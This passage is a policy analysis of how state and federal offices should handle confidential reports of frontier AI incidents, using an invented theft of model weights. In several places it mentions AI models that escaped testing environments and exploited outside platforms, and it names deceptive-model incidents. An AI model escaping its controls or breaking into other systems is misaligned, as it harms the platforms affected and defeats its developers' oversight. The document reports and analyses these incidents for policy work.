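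Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026, would instead have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The listed risks are a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's controls, if they could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

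That deadline would do little in February 2027. An evaluator might not be due for months, and would then have to conclude that the stolen copy made a cyberattack on that scale imminent. Commerce could involve CAISI quickly, but an investigation of a foreign intelligence service wouldn't start at Commerce. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, adds that the draft would override certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, so it could remove a late route to the federal government without providing an earlier one.

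Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill for other reasons too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). For now, companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

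A smaller AI whistleblower bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, could matter more in version A. It would protect employees who tell the federal government about security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal AI technology, and it has no injury condition. Under that bill, an engineer at a company that had decided to keep quiet could call the FBI with much more confidence than under current state law.

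### Reasons to hesitate

A developer may give the FBI everything it has and get very little back, though it would learn even less about the thieves if it didn't report the theft. If the NSA finds the stolen model running on a foreign government's computers, that finding will be classified. The company's engineers may never hear of it, and they could be left not knowing which of their defenses the thieves had studied. Agencies can share more by writing an unclassified version of a finding that leaves out how they learned it, or by briefing an employee who has a security clearance. The 2015 Act directs them to set up procedures for both. Because a clearance can take months, a large developer should have at least two cleared people before a theft.

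Companies also worry about losing control of the response. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, can prosecute companies as well as hackers. In December 2026 it issued a memo on corporate use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the department promised to prosecute AI misconduct but said it would not act as a general regulator. Incident response and enforcement overlap more closely on the task force, because co-chair Andrew Ferguson also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Duball noted reports that the commission was escalating a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Michael has threatened export controls if AI companies don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

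These fears are reasonable, and a company can address some of them by choosing whom to call and what to hand over. FBI agents normally work from copies of logs that the company consents to provide, and it can limit that consent in writing. The company still decides when to shut down servers or replace logins, though agents may ask it to wait so that they can watch the intruders. While the 2015 Act remains in force, it limits how indicators shared through CISA's system can be used. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a November 2026 recommendation by the task force that agencies limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. The recommendation does not grant immunity, and it wouldn't bind a state attorney general.

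Calling the FBI can help a publicly traded company keep some control over when it discloses a cyber incident. Securities rules require the company to disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The U.S. Attorney General can delay that disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and companies ask for the delay through the FBI. A company that hasn't spoken to the FBI may have to announce a theft while the thieves are still in its network. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, so the disclosure rule will matter to at least one leading developer.

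State officials have a different reason to hold back reports. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FBI is part of that department, so a Cal OES official might wonder whether a report sent to the bureau would be used as evidence that California's system was pointless or too burdensome. Federal officials may doubt that a state office can protect intelligence, and so tell it nothing about what they found.

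That distrust is a poor reason to keep a theft from the FBI. An agent investigating a break-in doesn't need arguments about preemption, and the state can send the facts of the theft without internal comments on its program. A written promise limiting how the FBI may use the report would help. If the official is still unwilling to send the report, he can phone the company and urge it to call the FBI itself, which would probably get the evidence there sooner.

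## Publishing anonymized totals

If the receiving offices keep the San Francisco company's reports secret, most people's only official source on the theft will be an annual summary that omits company names. In version B, that summary may describe a single incident at one of about six companies, which is hard to do without revealing which company it was. In version A, the theft is never counted in the summary.

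### The annual reports

Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The DFS office has the same duty from January 1, 2028. Under the New York State Senate text, its report must also contain recommended changes to the act, other relevant developments, and any other information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. Both laws forbid either office to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

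That list doesn't cover a company's reputation. Only the word "anonymized" protects it, and neither law defines that word. Each office will have to decide whether a report still counts as anonymized when a well-informed reader has an even chance of guessing the company.

California's report goes to the legislature and the governor. New York's goes to the governor, the legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees. Neither law expressly requires the office to post its report online, but California's will probably appear there, since Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page already lists its earlier reports, including several on Cal-CSIC.

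California's first report, covering 2026, is due on January 1, 2027, and doesn't appear to have come out as of early December 2026. The state's tracker page for the report, State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed a due date every January 1 from 2027 to 2038 and no filings when last archived in August. The company in version B files in May 2027, so its incident should appear in the reports due from both states on January 1, 2028, almost eight months later.

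The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, so an Illinois total couldn't cover a full year before 2028. It would also count mostly the same incidents as the other two states' totals, because the same companies file in all three. Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish totals, but the office could choose to, since a bare count seldom reveals anything confidential. A European total would be especially useful because developers that signed the Code of Practice should report the theft in version A.

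### A public list of suspects

Brookings estimated that California's law covers five to eight large developers. New York will publish their names. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the DFS office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, omitting only their contact details. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the registration deadline as January 1, 2027, a year before New York's first annual report.

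Anyone trying to work out which company an annual report describes can therefore start with a short official list. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but aren't on the list. This makes the listed companies only a little harder to identify, because few companies with revenue under $500 million can pay for training on this scale.

### From one in six to one in two

Suppose that six developers are covered and Cal OES's report for 2027 contains this line:

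> April 2027: one theft of model weights, through a contractor's login.

A reader who knows nothing else has a one in six chance of guessing the right developer, but a journalist or a rival would know more. The table adds four invented facts, each ruling out one developer.

| Outside fact | Published detail it works on | Developers left | Chance of naming the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
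| One developer lets anyone download the weights of all its models | Theft of weights | 5 | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| One chief executive told Congress in December that nobody had ever stolen the company's weights | Theft of weights | 4 | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| One developer began training its first frontier model in May | Month | 3 | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| One developer's safety framework bars contractors from its network | Contractor's login | 2 | 1 in 2 (50%) |

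A reader's chance of identifying the right developer is one divided by the number not yet ruled out, provided the reader has no reason to suspect one more than another. If two remain and one employed three times as many contractors, the reader might be 75% sure that the theft happened there. Executives at whichever of the two had no theft can name the other with certainty, because they know that nobody stole their own weights.

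The thieves already know whom they robbed, but they would learn from the line in the published table that the company had noticed the theft and found out how they got in. Anonymity mainly protects the company from customers, investors, competitors and the injured patients' lawyers, who might connect an April date with news coverage of the hospital attack.

Leaving out details makes the developer harder to identify. Without the month, readers can no longer rule out the developer that began training in May, and the chance of guessing correctly falls to one in three. Also leaving out the contractor's login lowers it to one in four. If Cal OES published only the number of critical safety incidents of all kinds, none of the four facts would rule anyone out, and the chance would return to one in six.

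### What a minimum count leaves

Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by withholding small numbers. Medicare's data rules, for instance, prohibit publishing any count of patients from 1 to 10. The table applies a minimum of three and a minimum of five to an invented year in which Cal OES reviewed four incidents. It prints zeros, as is common practice.

| Type of incident | True count | Minimum of three | Minimum of five |
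|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft causing injury | 1 | Hidden | Hidden |
| Deceptive model | 3 | 3 | Hidden |
| Loss of control causing injury | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | Hidden | Hidden |

With a minimum of three, Cal OES has to hide the total of four, even though it is large enough to print, because a reader could subtract three from it and recover the single theft. With a minimum of five, Cal OES can publish only the zeros.

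Even then, if the office prints zeros and hides small numbers, readers can tell that a hidden number means at least one theft. To conceal that, the office would have to print "fewer than three" for zeros as well, and legislators could no longer tell a year with one or two thefts from a year with none.

The minimum also has to count developers instead of incidents, because three incidents at one developer would meet a minimum of three while describing only that developer. With six developers, a minimum of five would let Cal OES publish the number of weight thefts only if at least five of them had weights stolen in the same year. Minimum counts suit hospitals with thousands of patients but are close to useless with so few developers, and an office that used one every year would arguably fail in its duty to report on the incidents.

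### Other choices for the person compiling the report

A range, such as "one to three thefts", lets the office admit that something happened without giving the exact number. It does little for anonymity, because a reader can use the same process of elimination on a range. It also hides changes within the range, so an alarming rise from one theft to three would not change the published figure.

Combining several years into one total hides the date better. A line reading "three weight thefts, 2027 to 2029" would give the journalist a much longer period to search. The periods must not overlap, because if one report gave a total for 2027 and 2028 and the next gave a total for all three years, anyone could subtract to get the figure for 2029. Legislators, however, would learn nothing about a theft in early 2027 until 2030, and the office would still have to put something about each year's incidents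 in that year's report.

Pooling totals across states adds few companies. In version B, the San Francisco company files in California, New York and Illinois, so adding the three totals would count one theft three times. The offices would need to match their reports before counting them. Narayan proposes that states share confidential frontier AI reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform, which could make the matching easier. A joint figure would stop readers from mistaking one theft for three, but it would hide differences in how each office applies the definition. Pooling with the AI Office would add more companies, but it would mix thefts that injured someone with thefts that didn't.

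The office can publish lessons without mentioning an event. In the example, it could advise developers to require hardware keys for contractors and to set transfer alarms low enough to catch slow copying. It should leave out the company's actual alarm setting. Such advice is probably the most useful thing the office can tell other developers, though they should have received the warning months earlier through a Cal-CSIC alert. But readers can't tell whether the advice comes from a real theft or a textbook, so companies might give it less weight. Lessons would fit in New York's report under information relevant to frontier model safety.

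A further delay would give investigators more time and the contractor's other clients a chance to fix the same weakness. The office could publish the bare total in January 2028 and describe the method two years later. The company may become easier to identify in the meantime as more facts come out, especially if the patients sue, but being identified should do less harm by then. However, the Legislature might rewrite the law in 2028 without knowing how the thieves got in.

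Federal agencies sometimes put sensitive details in a classified annex, but a state office can't classify information on its own authority, and few state legislators have security clearances. The office could instead give selected legislators a confidential briefing or supplement. The ban on harmful details covers the whole annual report, so the office should send the supplement separately under its power to share incident reports. The public would learn nothing from the supplement, and in California the legislators' copy would be less protected from records requests than the copy at Cal OES.

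For version B, the best combination is probably an exact total for all critical safety incidents, with no breakdown by month or method, and a separate list of lessons. Unless investigators object, the office should also publish how many of the reports it passed to a federal agency and how quickly. Without those two numbers, the public could not tell from an annual report whether the information reached anyone who could act against a foreign state.

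### ENISA's yearly totals

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published anonymized totals for more than a decade. Telecom operators report significant incidents to their national authorities. The authorities send summaries to ENISA, which removes the names of the companies and countries. Providers of "trust services", such as electronic signatures and website certificates, report in much the same way.

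*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers the first group, and *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers the second.

| | Telecom | Trust services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2024 | 188 | 44 |
| Incidents in 2023 | 156 | 63 |
| System failures, 2024 | 113 | 28 |
| Human errors, 2024 | 35 | 10 |
| Natural phenomena, 2024 | 25 | 0 |
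| Malicious actions, 2024 | 15 | 6 |
| User hours lost, 2024 | 1,743 million | 618 million |
| All incidents collected | 1,930 since 2012 | 287 since 2017 |

A plain count of incidents can be misleading. Six malicious incidents made up 14% of the trust-service total but caused 92% of the lost user hours, where a user hour is one user without service for one hour. A count of model thefts would have the same weakness, because one stolen frontier model could matter more than several stolen older ones. A developer's commercial losses would be a poor substitute for user hours, and there is no obvious better measure.

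Each incident falls into one of six types, from a service outage to a near miss, such as an attack that ends up in a decoy network. ENISA also records the root cause, the technical causes, the services and equipment affected, and the severity. Its public charting tool shows totals, which anyone can sort by sector, type, cause, year, number of users and duration. Officials from the national authorities can also look up individual incidents in the same system. The American states have no shared system like this for AI incidents.

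ENISA doesn't apply a minimum count to the totals it publishes. Naydenov and colleagues list a single near miss among the 2024 telecom incidents, and three cases of arson that led to 93 million lost user hours. A determined reader could probably match one of these fires to a news story, but most entries are hard to trace because they could have come from any of the many operators in more than 25 countries.

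The trust-services report also describes five incidents individually. In one, a provider suffered a ransomware attack that didn't reach the systems behind its signature services. The provider disconnected everything as a precaution and didn't have to revoke any certificates. The description includes the cause and the equipment affected but omits the company, country and date. An entry in the same style for version B might read: "Malicious action. Stolen login. Model storage. An unauthorized party copied a model's weights, and people were later injured." In the six-developer example, a reader of that entry would have a one in four chance of naming the company. California can use ENISA's fields for its own records but shouldn't publish all of them.

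Totals can be of little use even when they cover many incidents. CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post by Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team, criticizes the EU-wide statistics in ENISA's tool. In those statistics, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions for years, until malicious actions overtook them in 2025. Lendl couldn't tell from the published data whether attacks had increased, whether new reporting rules had changed what companies report, or whether the change came from a few countries. In Austria's figures, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones. Lendl concluded that the EU totals weren't fit for decision-making.

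California could soon have the same problem. If it widens its definition of a critical safety incident in 2027, as the administration has recommended, the number of reports may jump without any increase in thefts. Cal OES should count incidents that meet the old definition separately for a few years, and keep voluntary reports apart from mandatory ones. But there are so few incidents that each split makes a company easier to identify, so Cal OES may have to explain the change in words instead of publishing separate counts.

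### When the report is empty

California's first annual report may well contain no incidents. No company is publicly known to have filed an incident report in 2026, and the state said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Yet in November the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A total of zero from Cal OES would therefore badly mislead anyone who relied on it alone to judge the year.

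The objection is stronger for weight theft, because a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. Thieves could copy the weights of all six developers in 2027, and California could still accurately report that no weight breach had met the legal definition. Reporting zero might even do harm if legislators or insurers took it as evidence that developers' security was working.

The total could be wrong in other ways. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to declare that it had nothing to report, so Cal OES can't distinguish a company with no incidents from one that withheld a report or misread the law. The total could miss incidents that developers reported only to the police under the 24-hour duty, and it might be zero every year if California accepted federal reports instead.

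The main reply is that an accurate zero is still useful. If the state counts no incidents in a year when dozens made the news, legislators have good evidence that the threshold is too high. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. But a legislator who skims a one-line report won't know what the threshold is, and so won't see the zero as evidence against it.

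Cal OES can fix that part without any change in the law, because SB 53 doesn't stop it from explaining its numbers:

> We reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026. The law counts a theft of model weights as one only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers don't have to tell us about other thefts, and we don't know whether there were any.

Cal OES presumably knows about the gap, since the state consulted it on the November recommendations. New York's office has less excuse for leaving the gap out of its report, which must include any changes to the act that the office recommends.

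ENISA sets a good precedent by distinguishing countries that had no incidents from countries that did not report. Naydenov and colleagues report that 12 of the 24 national bodies that sent in trust-service figures for 2024 had no incidents. They also warn that six countries that had reported the year before were missing, so the fall from 63 incidents to 44 might not be real. A state could make the same distinction if every covered developer had to send a short yearly statement, even when it had nothing to report.

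The DFS office might be able to require such a statement under its power to consider additional reporting. It could use the statement to ask developers a question missing from the incident form, which is whether anyone copied their model weights without permission that year, whether or not anyone was hurt. If the office could ask this, it would learn about version A by the end of the year and could publish the result as "one of six developers" without giving the month or method.

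## Whether confidentiality brings in more and better reports

A yearly question about stolen weights would help only if companies answered it honestly. Supporters of secrecy argue that a company will be more honest with an office that keeps its answers confidential. California's legislative finding doesn't use this argument, but candor matters a great deal in the example theft, because the company doesn't have to disclose most of the useful facts. The argument has four premises:

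1. Companies fear what will happen if an incident becomes known.
2. Because of that fear, they report fewer incidents or leave out details.
3. A promise of confidentiality removes enough of the fear to change what they report.
4. The office that receives the reports acts on them.

If one of these is false, confidentiality may still keep details from thieves, but it won't produce better reports that people use. No study appears to have compared confidential with public reporting of the same kind of security breach. The evidence comes from stock markets, aviation, hospitals and federal cybersecurity programs, and none of these settings closely resembles a theft from one of the few AI developers.

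### Fear of exposure

Companies hide some attacks, and they seem to hide the worst ones. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones. The paper estimates that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

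A developer worth $100 billion would lose $3.6 billion if its value fell 3.6%, while California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million. A company that expected its report to leak would have little financial reason to file it.

Fear of a regulator can also outweigh a legal duty. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft quiet for a year, despite state laws that required breach notices.

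OpenAI's recent experience may make other developers wary of disclosing incidents. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself, and California sued it less than four months later, as CalMatters reported. The company kept notifying affected organizations after the state opened its investigation, so the threat of enforcement didn't stop it from disclosing altogether. But Duball also described a report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been the contact for outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had violated its policies. Engineers elsewhere may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, and a public-records exemption won't reassure them.

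Victims of cyberattacks have reasons besides publicity for not reporting them. For seven months from July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see who its victims were. Only about 20% had contacted law enforcement. The FBI doesn't usually publish victims' names, and in this case it could have given victims the keys to unlock their files. Some presumably expected no help or had decided to pay. But they had no general legal duty to report, so the figure is a poor guide to how often AI developers would comply with such a duty.

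### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

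1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes what happened and puts their name and telephone number on a detachable strip.
2. At least two analysts read the report. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the people who can fix it without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more details.
4. NASA returns the strip as proof of filing and removes names and other identifying details from the report.
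5. NASA publishes many of the resulting accounts in a searchable database.

The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person filed within ten days and meets certain other conditions. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and roughly 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. But air traffic also grew, filing became easier, and the waiver gave pilots an incentive to report. The totals therefore don't show how much of the increase was due to confidentiality. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

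Denmark is a closer comparison because its reporting is mandatory. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and exempted the reports from public access. The law also made it an offense to fail to report or to breach confidentiality. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

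An increase of that size is hard to explain by chance or changes in traffic. It supports the idea that people report more when they feel safe, even if the law already requires it. But Denmark introduced the duty to report, confidentiality and protection from punishment together, so we can't tell how much confidentiality alone would have increased reporting. Many of the extra reports were about minor events.

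NASA publishes what happened in aviation incidents but conceals who made the mistake. SB 53 keeps both confidential, apart from the annual summary. NASA's approach is therefore good evidence for protecting the source of a report, but not for keeping the lessons of an incident secret.

### Confidential and public reporting by hospitals

Hospitals offer something closer to a direct comparison, because some American states publish reports of medical errors and others keep them confidential. *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman et al., 2005) surveyed hospital leaders in six states with different rules and received 203 responses, a rate of 63%.

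| Leaders' opinion of a mandatory system without confidentiality | Share |
|---|---|
| It would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own system | 69% |
| It would encourage lawsuits | 79% |
| It would have no effect on patient safety, or harm it | 73% |

These are predictions by people with an interest in secrecy, not counts of reports. Leaders in states that already published reports were also less opposed to publication. Of those leaders, 22% were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% in other states. Publication may have turned out to be less damaging than they had feared, or states where hospitals objected less may have been more likely to adopt it.

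An audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2012 suggests that confidentiality isn't the main problem. Its reviewers used medical records to identify harm to Medicare patients, then checked how much of it had reached state reporting systems. Out of every 100 harmful events in the country:

- about 60 happened in states that had a reporting system
- 12 met a state's definition of a reportable event
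- 1 reached the state.

Perfect confidentiality could have added at most 11 reports to that one, and would have added fewer in practice because hospitals' own reporting systems hadn't identified most of the missing events. The definitions excluded far more events. California's injury threshold also excludes version A, no matter how much the company trusts Cal OES.

### Whether offices use what they receive

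The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies very strong legal protection for sharing cyber threat indicators. By mid-2018, about 190 non-federal organizations were receiving indicators through the Department of Homeland Security's automated system, but only six were sending any.

The department's inspector general later found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93%, largely because a major federal participant stopped sending them. The Act's protections didn't change during those years, so weaker confidentiality can't explain the decline. An earlier audit had found that many indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. For example, a hospital can do little with a server address if it doesn't know what the attackers were using it for.

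Confidentiality can also keep reports of a danger from the people who need them. For years the Food and Drug Administration let some medical device makers file malfunction summaries in a database that doctors couldn't search. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database listed 84 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The agency ended the program and released the data in 2019.

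The manufacturers had sent their reports to the regulator, but a surgeon choosing a stapler saw fewer than 1% of them. The case undermines the assumption that information will reach the right people once a regulator has it. It doesn't justify releasing the developer's alarm settings, because those could help a foreign intelligence service and a stapler's failure rate could not.

### What carries over to a handful of developers

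If a state penalizes companies for not filing, it can probably obtain the four items on its form even if they don't trust it much. Confidentiality matters more for what a company can choose to leave out: its suspicion of a foreign government, its offer of evidence, and in version A the entire report. The Danish figures suggest that protection could encourage companies to share this information, but the cases of the Hive victims and the federal indicator system are reasons not to expect too much from it.

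The aviation systems also protect individuals, who worry about their jobs and licenses. A developer worries about customers, investors and lawsuits, and its lawyers will see that California's exemption doesn't stop the Attorney General from suing over the facts in a report. Both aviation systems combine secrecy with limits on punishment, as CIRCIA does for federal cyber reports, whereas the three state AI laws offer only secrecy. The evidence therefore supports that combination much better than it supports a public-records exemption alone.

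Removing names works in a system with 100,000 reports a year but not with five to eight large developers. Even in aviation, the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The theft is a crime, and version B has injured patients. NASA's system would be a better fit for smaller events, such as an intruder who reached the storage cluster but failed to copy anything. Developers could learn from dozens of those before one of them had a model stolen.

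### California's first year

There is no public figure for how many critical safety incident reports Cal OES received in 2026. It is also unknown whether any concerned model weights, or whether the office passed one to a federal agency. An Assembly committee questioned company executives and experts about the law's results at a hearing on October 27, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills in the next session, but the hearing does not appear to have produced a count of reports.

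The lack of a number is evidence about oversight, because SB 53 doesn't prevent Cal OES from giving the Legislature a bare count before the first annual report comes out.

SB 53's first year provides very little evidence on whether confidentiality brings in more or better reports. The best-known incidents fell below the reporting threshold, so the law's confidentiality never applied to them, and developers revealed some of them anyway. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of these incidents triggered the law.

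A supporter of publication could reasonably cite those disclosures as evidence that companies don't need confidentiality to disclose incidents. They are weaker evidence that companies would disclose weight theft. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken into its network, so OpenAI couldn't count on the incident staying private. When intruders copy a model, the developer may be the only victim that knows, so it can keep the theft secret. The 2026 disclosures were also incomplete, if the California Attorney General is right that OpenAI had told the public about only a third of its loss-of-control incidents.

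### Wider publication or tighter secrecy

Publication can prevent harm when readers can act on the information. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity-theft figures from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they required companies to tell people about breaches. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or change a password, and companies that expect to send one have a reason to improve their security.

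Most people can't do anything comparable about a stolen model, but other developers, hospitals and the contractor's clients can. Public reports would also put more pressure on companies than secret ones do. If customers never learn about a theft, a developer with weak security loses less business to a rival that spent more on protection. Journalists and researchers could check published reports against other evidence and notice when a company had said nothing. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive, speaking from the victim's side, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

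The first argument for tighter secrecy is that the thieves could use a published report to evade investigators. That danger is greatest in the first weeks, but it may last for years if a state attacker keeps using the same tools.

Confidentiality also matters most for voluntary reports, where the law is weakest. In version A, the company can avoid any risk of publicity by not reporting. If a voluntary report might appear on a government website, a company lawyer would have a strong argument against filing it. California could better protect voluntary reports by covering them expressly, limiting their use in enforcement, and penalizing officials who leak them, as Denmark does.

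Both sides have a good point, but mostly about different information. The evidence for publication concerns facts that let people protect themselves, such as the attack method, while the evidence for secrecy concerns the source of a report and the details of an active investigation. The two sides conflict over the developer's name. Publishing it would put more pressure on developers to improve security, but would also make them more tempted to conceal a theft. Naming the company after a year or two seems defensible if the report was mandatory. If it was voluntary, the state should keep the name secret for as long as the law allows, because otherwise the company may not report.

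Any new secrecy rule should also say plainly that it doesn't prevent urgent sharing with an agency that can investigate the theft.

### The reform proposals

California's recent proposals would change which incidents companies report much more than what happens to the reports. SB 53 grew out of work that Governor Newsom had requested from academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events after a model's release, so that regulators could use their existing powers to deal with the problems it uncovered. It also recommended that reporting thresholds match the purpose of the policy. If the purpose is to prevent injury, a threshold that excludes the theft of model weights until someone is hurt is a poor match.

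OpenAI asked for changes to the law on August 21, 2026. As The Next Web describes the request, the law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in very well, but not the example theft, in which people got past the developer's own controls. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, but mainly to stop models from escaping.

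The governor's order of September 18, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), has the same emphasis. It directs the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. It doesn't mention stolen weights, the confidentiality of reports or their transfer to other agencies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

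Another part of the order might help version A more. It called for recommendations on placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs for periodic audits. An on-site verifier could learn about a theft that the company had decided not to report. Whether the verifier could or must tell anyone would depend on how lawmakers wrote the duty.

The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California, it recommends expanded incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A shutdown order would stop the developer's copy of the model but not the stolen one.

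The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* had appeared eight days earlier. Ziosi and colleagues pay more attention to what happens after a report arrives, and list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. One contributor has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI. All three organizations have a direct interest in those choices, though the move to Cal OES may give the office someone who has thought about how to triage reports.

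| Proposal | Who receives reports | What stays secret | Who else is told | Is version A reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Report, June 2025 | No agency named in its summary | Not specified; favors "public-facing information sharing" | Regulators with relevant powers | Left open |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Cal OES, as now | No change requested | No change requested | No |
| Governor's order, September 2026 | Cal OES, as now | No change requested | No change requested | No |
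| State report, November 2026 | The state | Not among the main recommendations | Not among the main recommendations | Unclear |
| *Trust but Verify*, November 2026 | Government | Companies disclose evidence and government verifies it | Depends on triage | Unclear |

Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law should cover thefts that injure no one. That change would help more in version A than anything in the governor's order, because Cal OES would receive the report in February. The office would still have no duty to tell the FBI.

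Academic proposals cover the choice of recipients in more detail. Noam Kolt and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), propose that developers share safety information with government, other developers and independent experts, and adapt what they share to each audience. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), draw on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. They separate the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency from decisions about whether reporting is mandatory, which reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. California could therefore keep reporting mandatory and still send reports to an office with no power to punish.

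Alejandro Ortega's 2025 proposal for a national-security incident regime fits the example theft better. Developers would have to notify a government agency, which would then help decide how they should change their safety and security procedures. The agency would be well placed to make the company fix its contractor logins. But company lawyers say as little as possible to that kind of agency.

Splitting the work between two bodies could reduce that problem. A developer would report an actual theft to the FBI within a day, under a rule limiting how the report could be used against the company. A separate body without enforcement powers, like NASA in aviation, would collect reports of failed break-ins from every developer and circulate the attackers' methods. Regulators could still subpoena the underlying facts.
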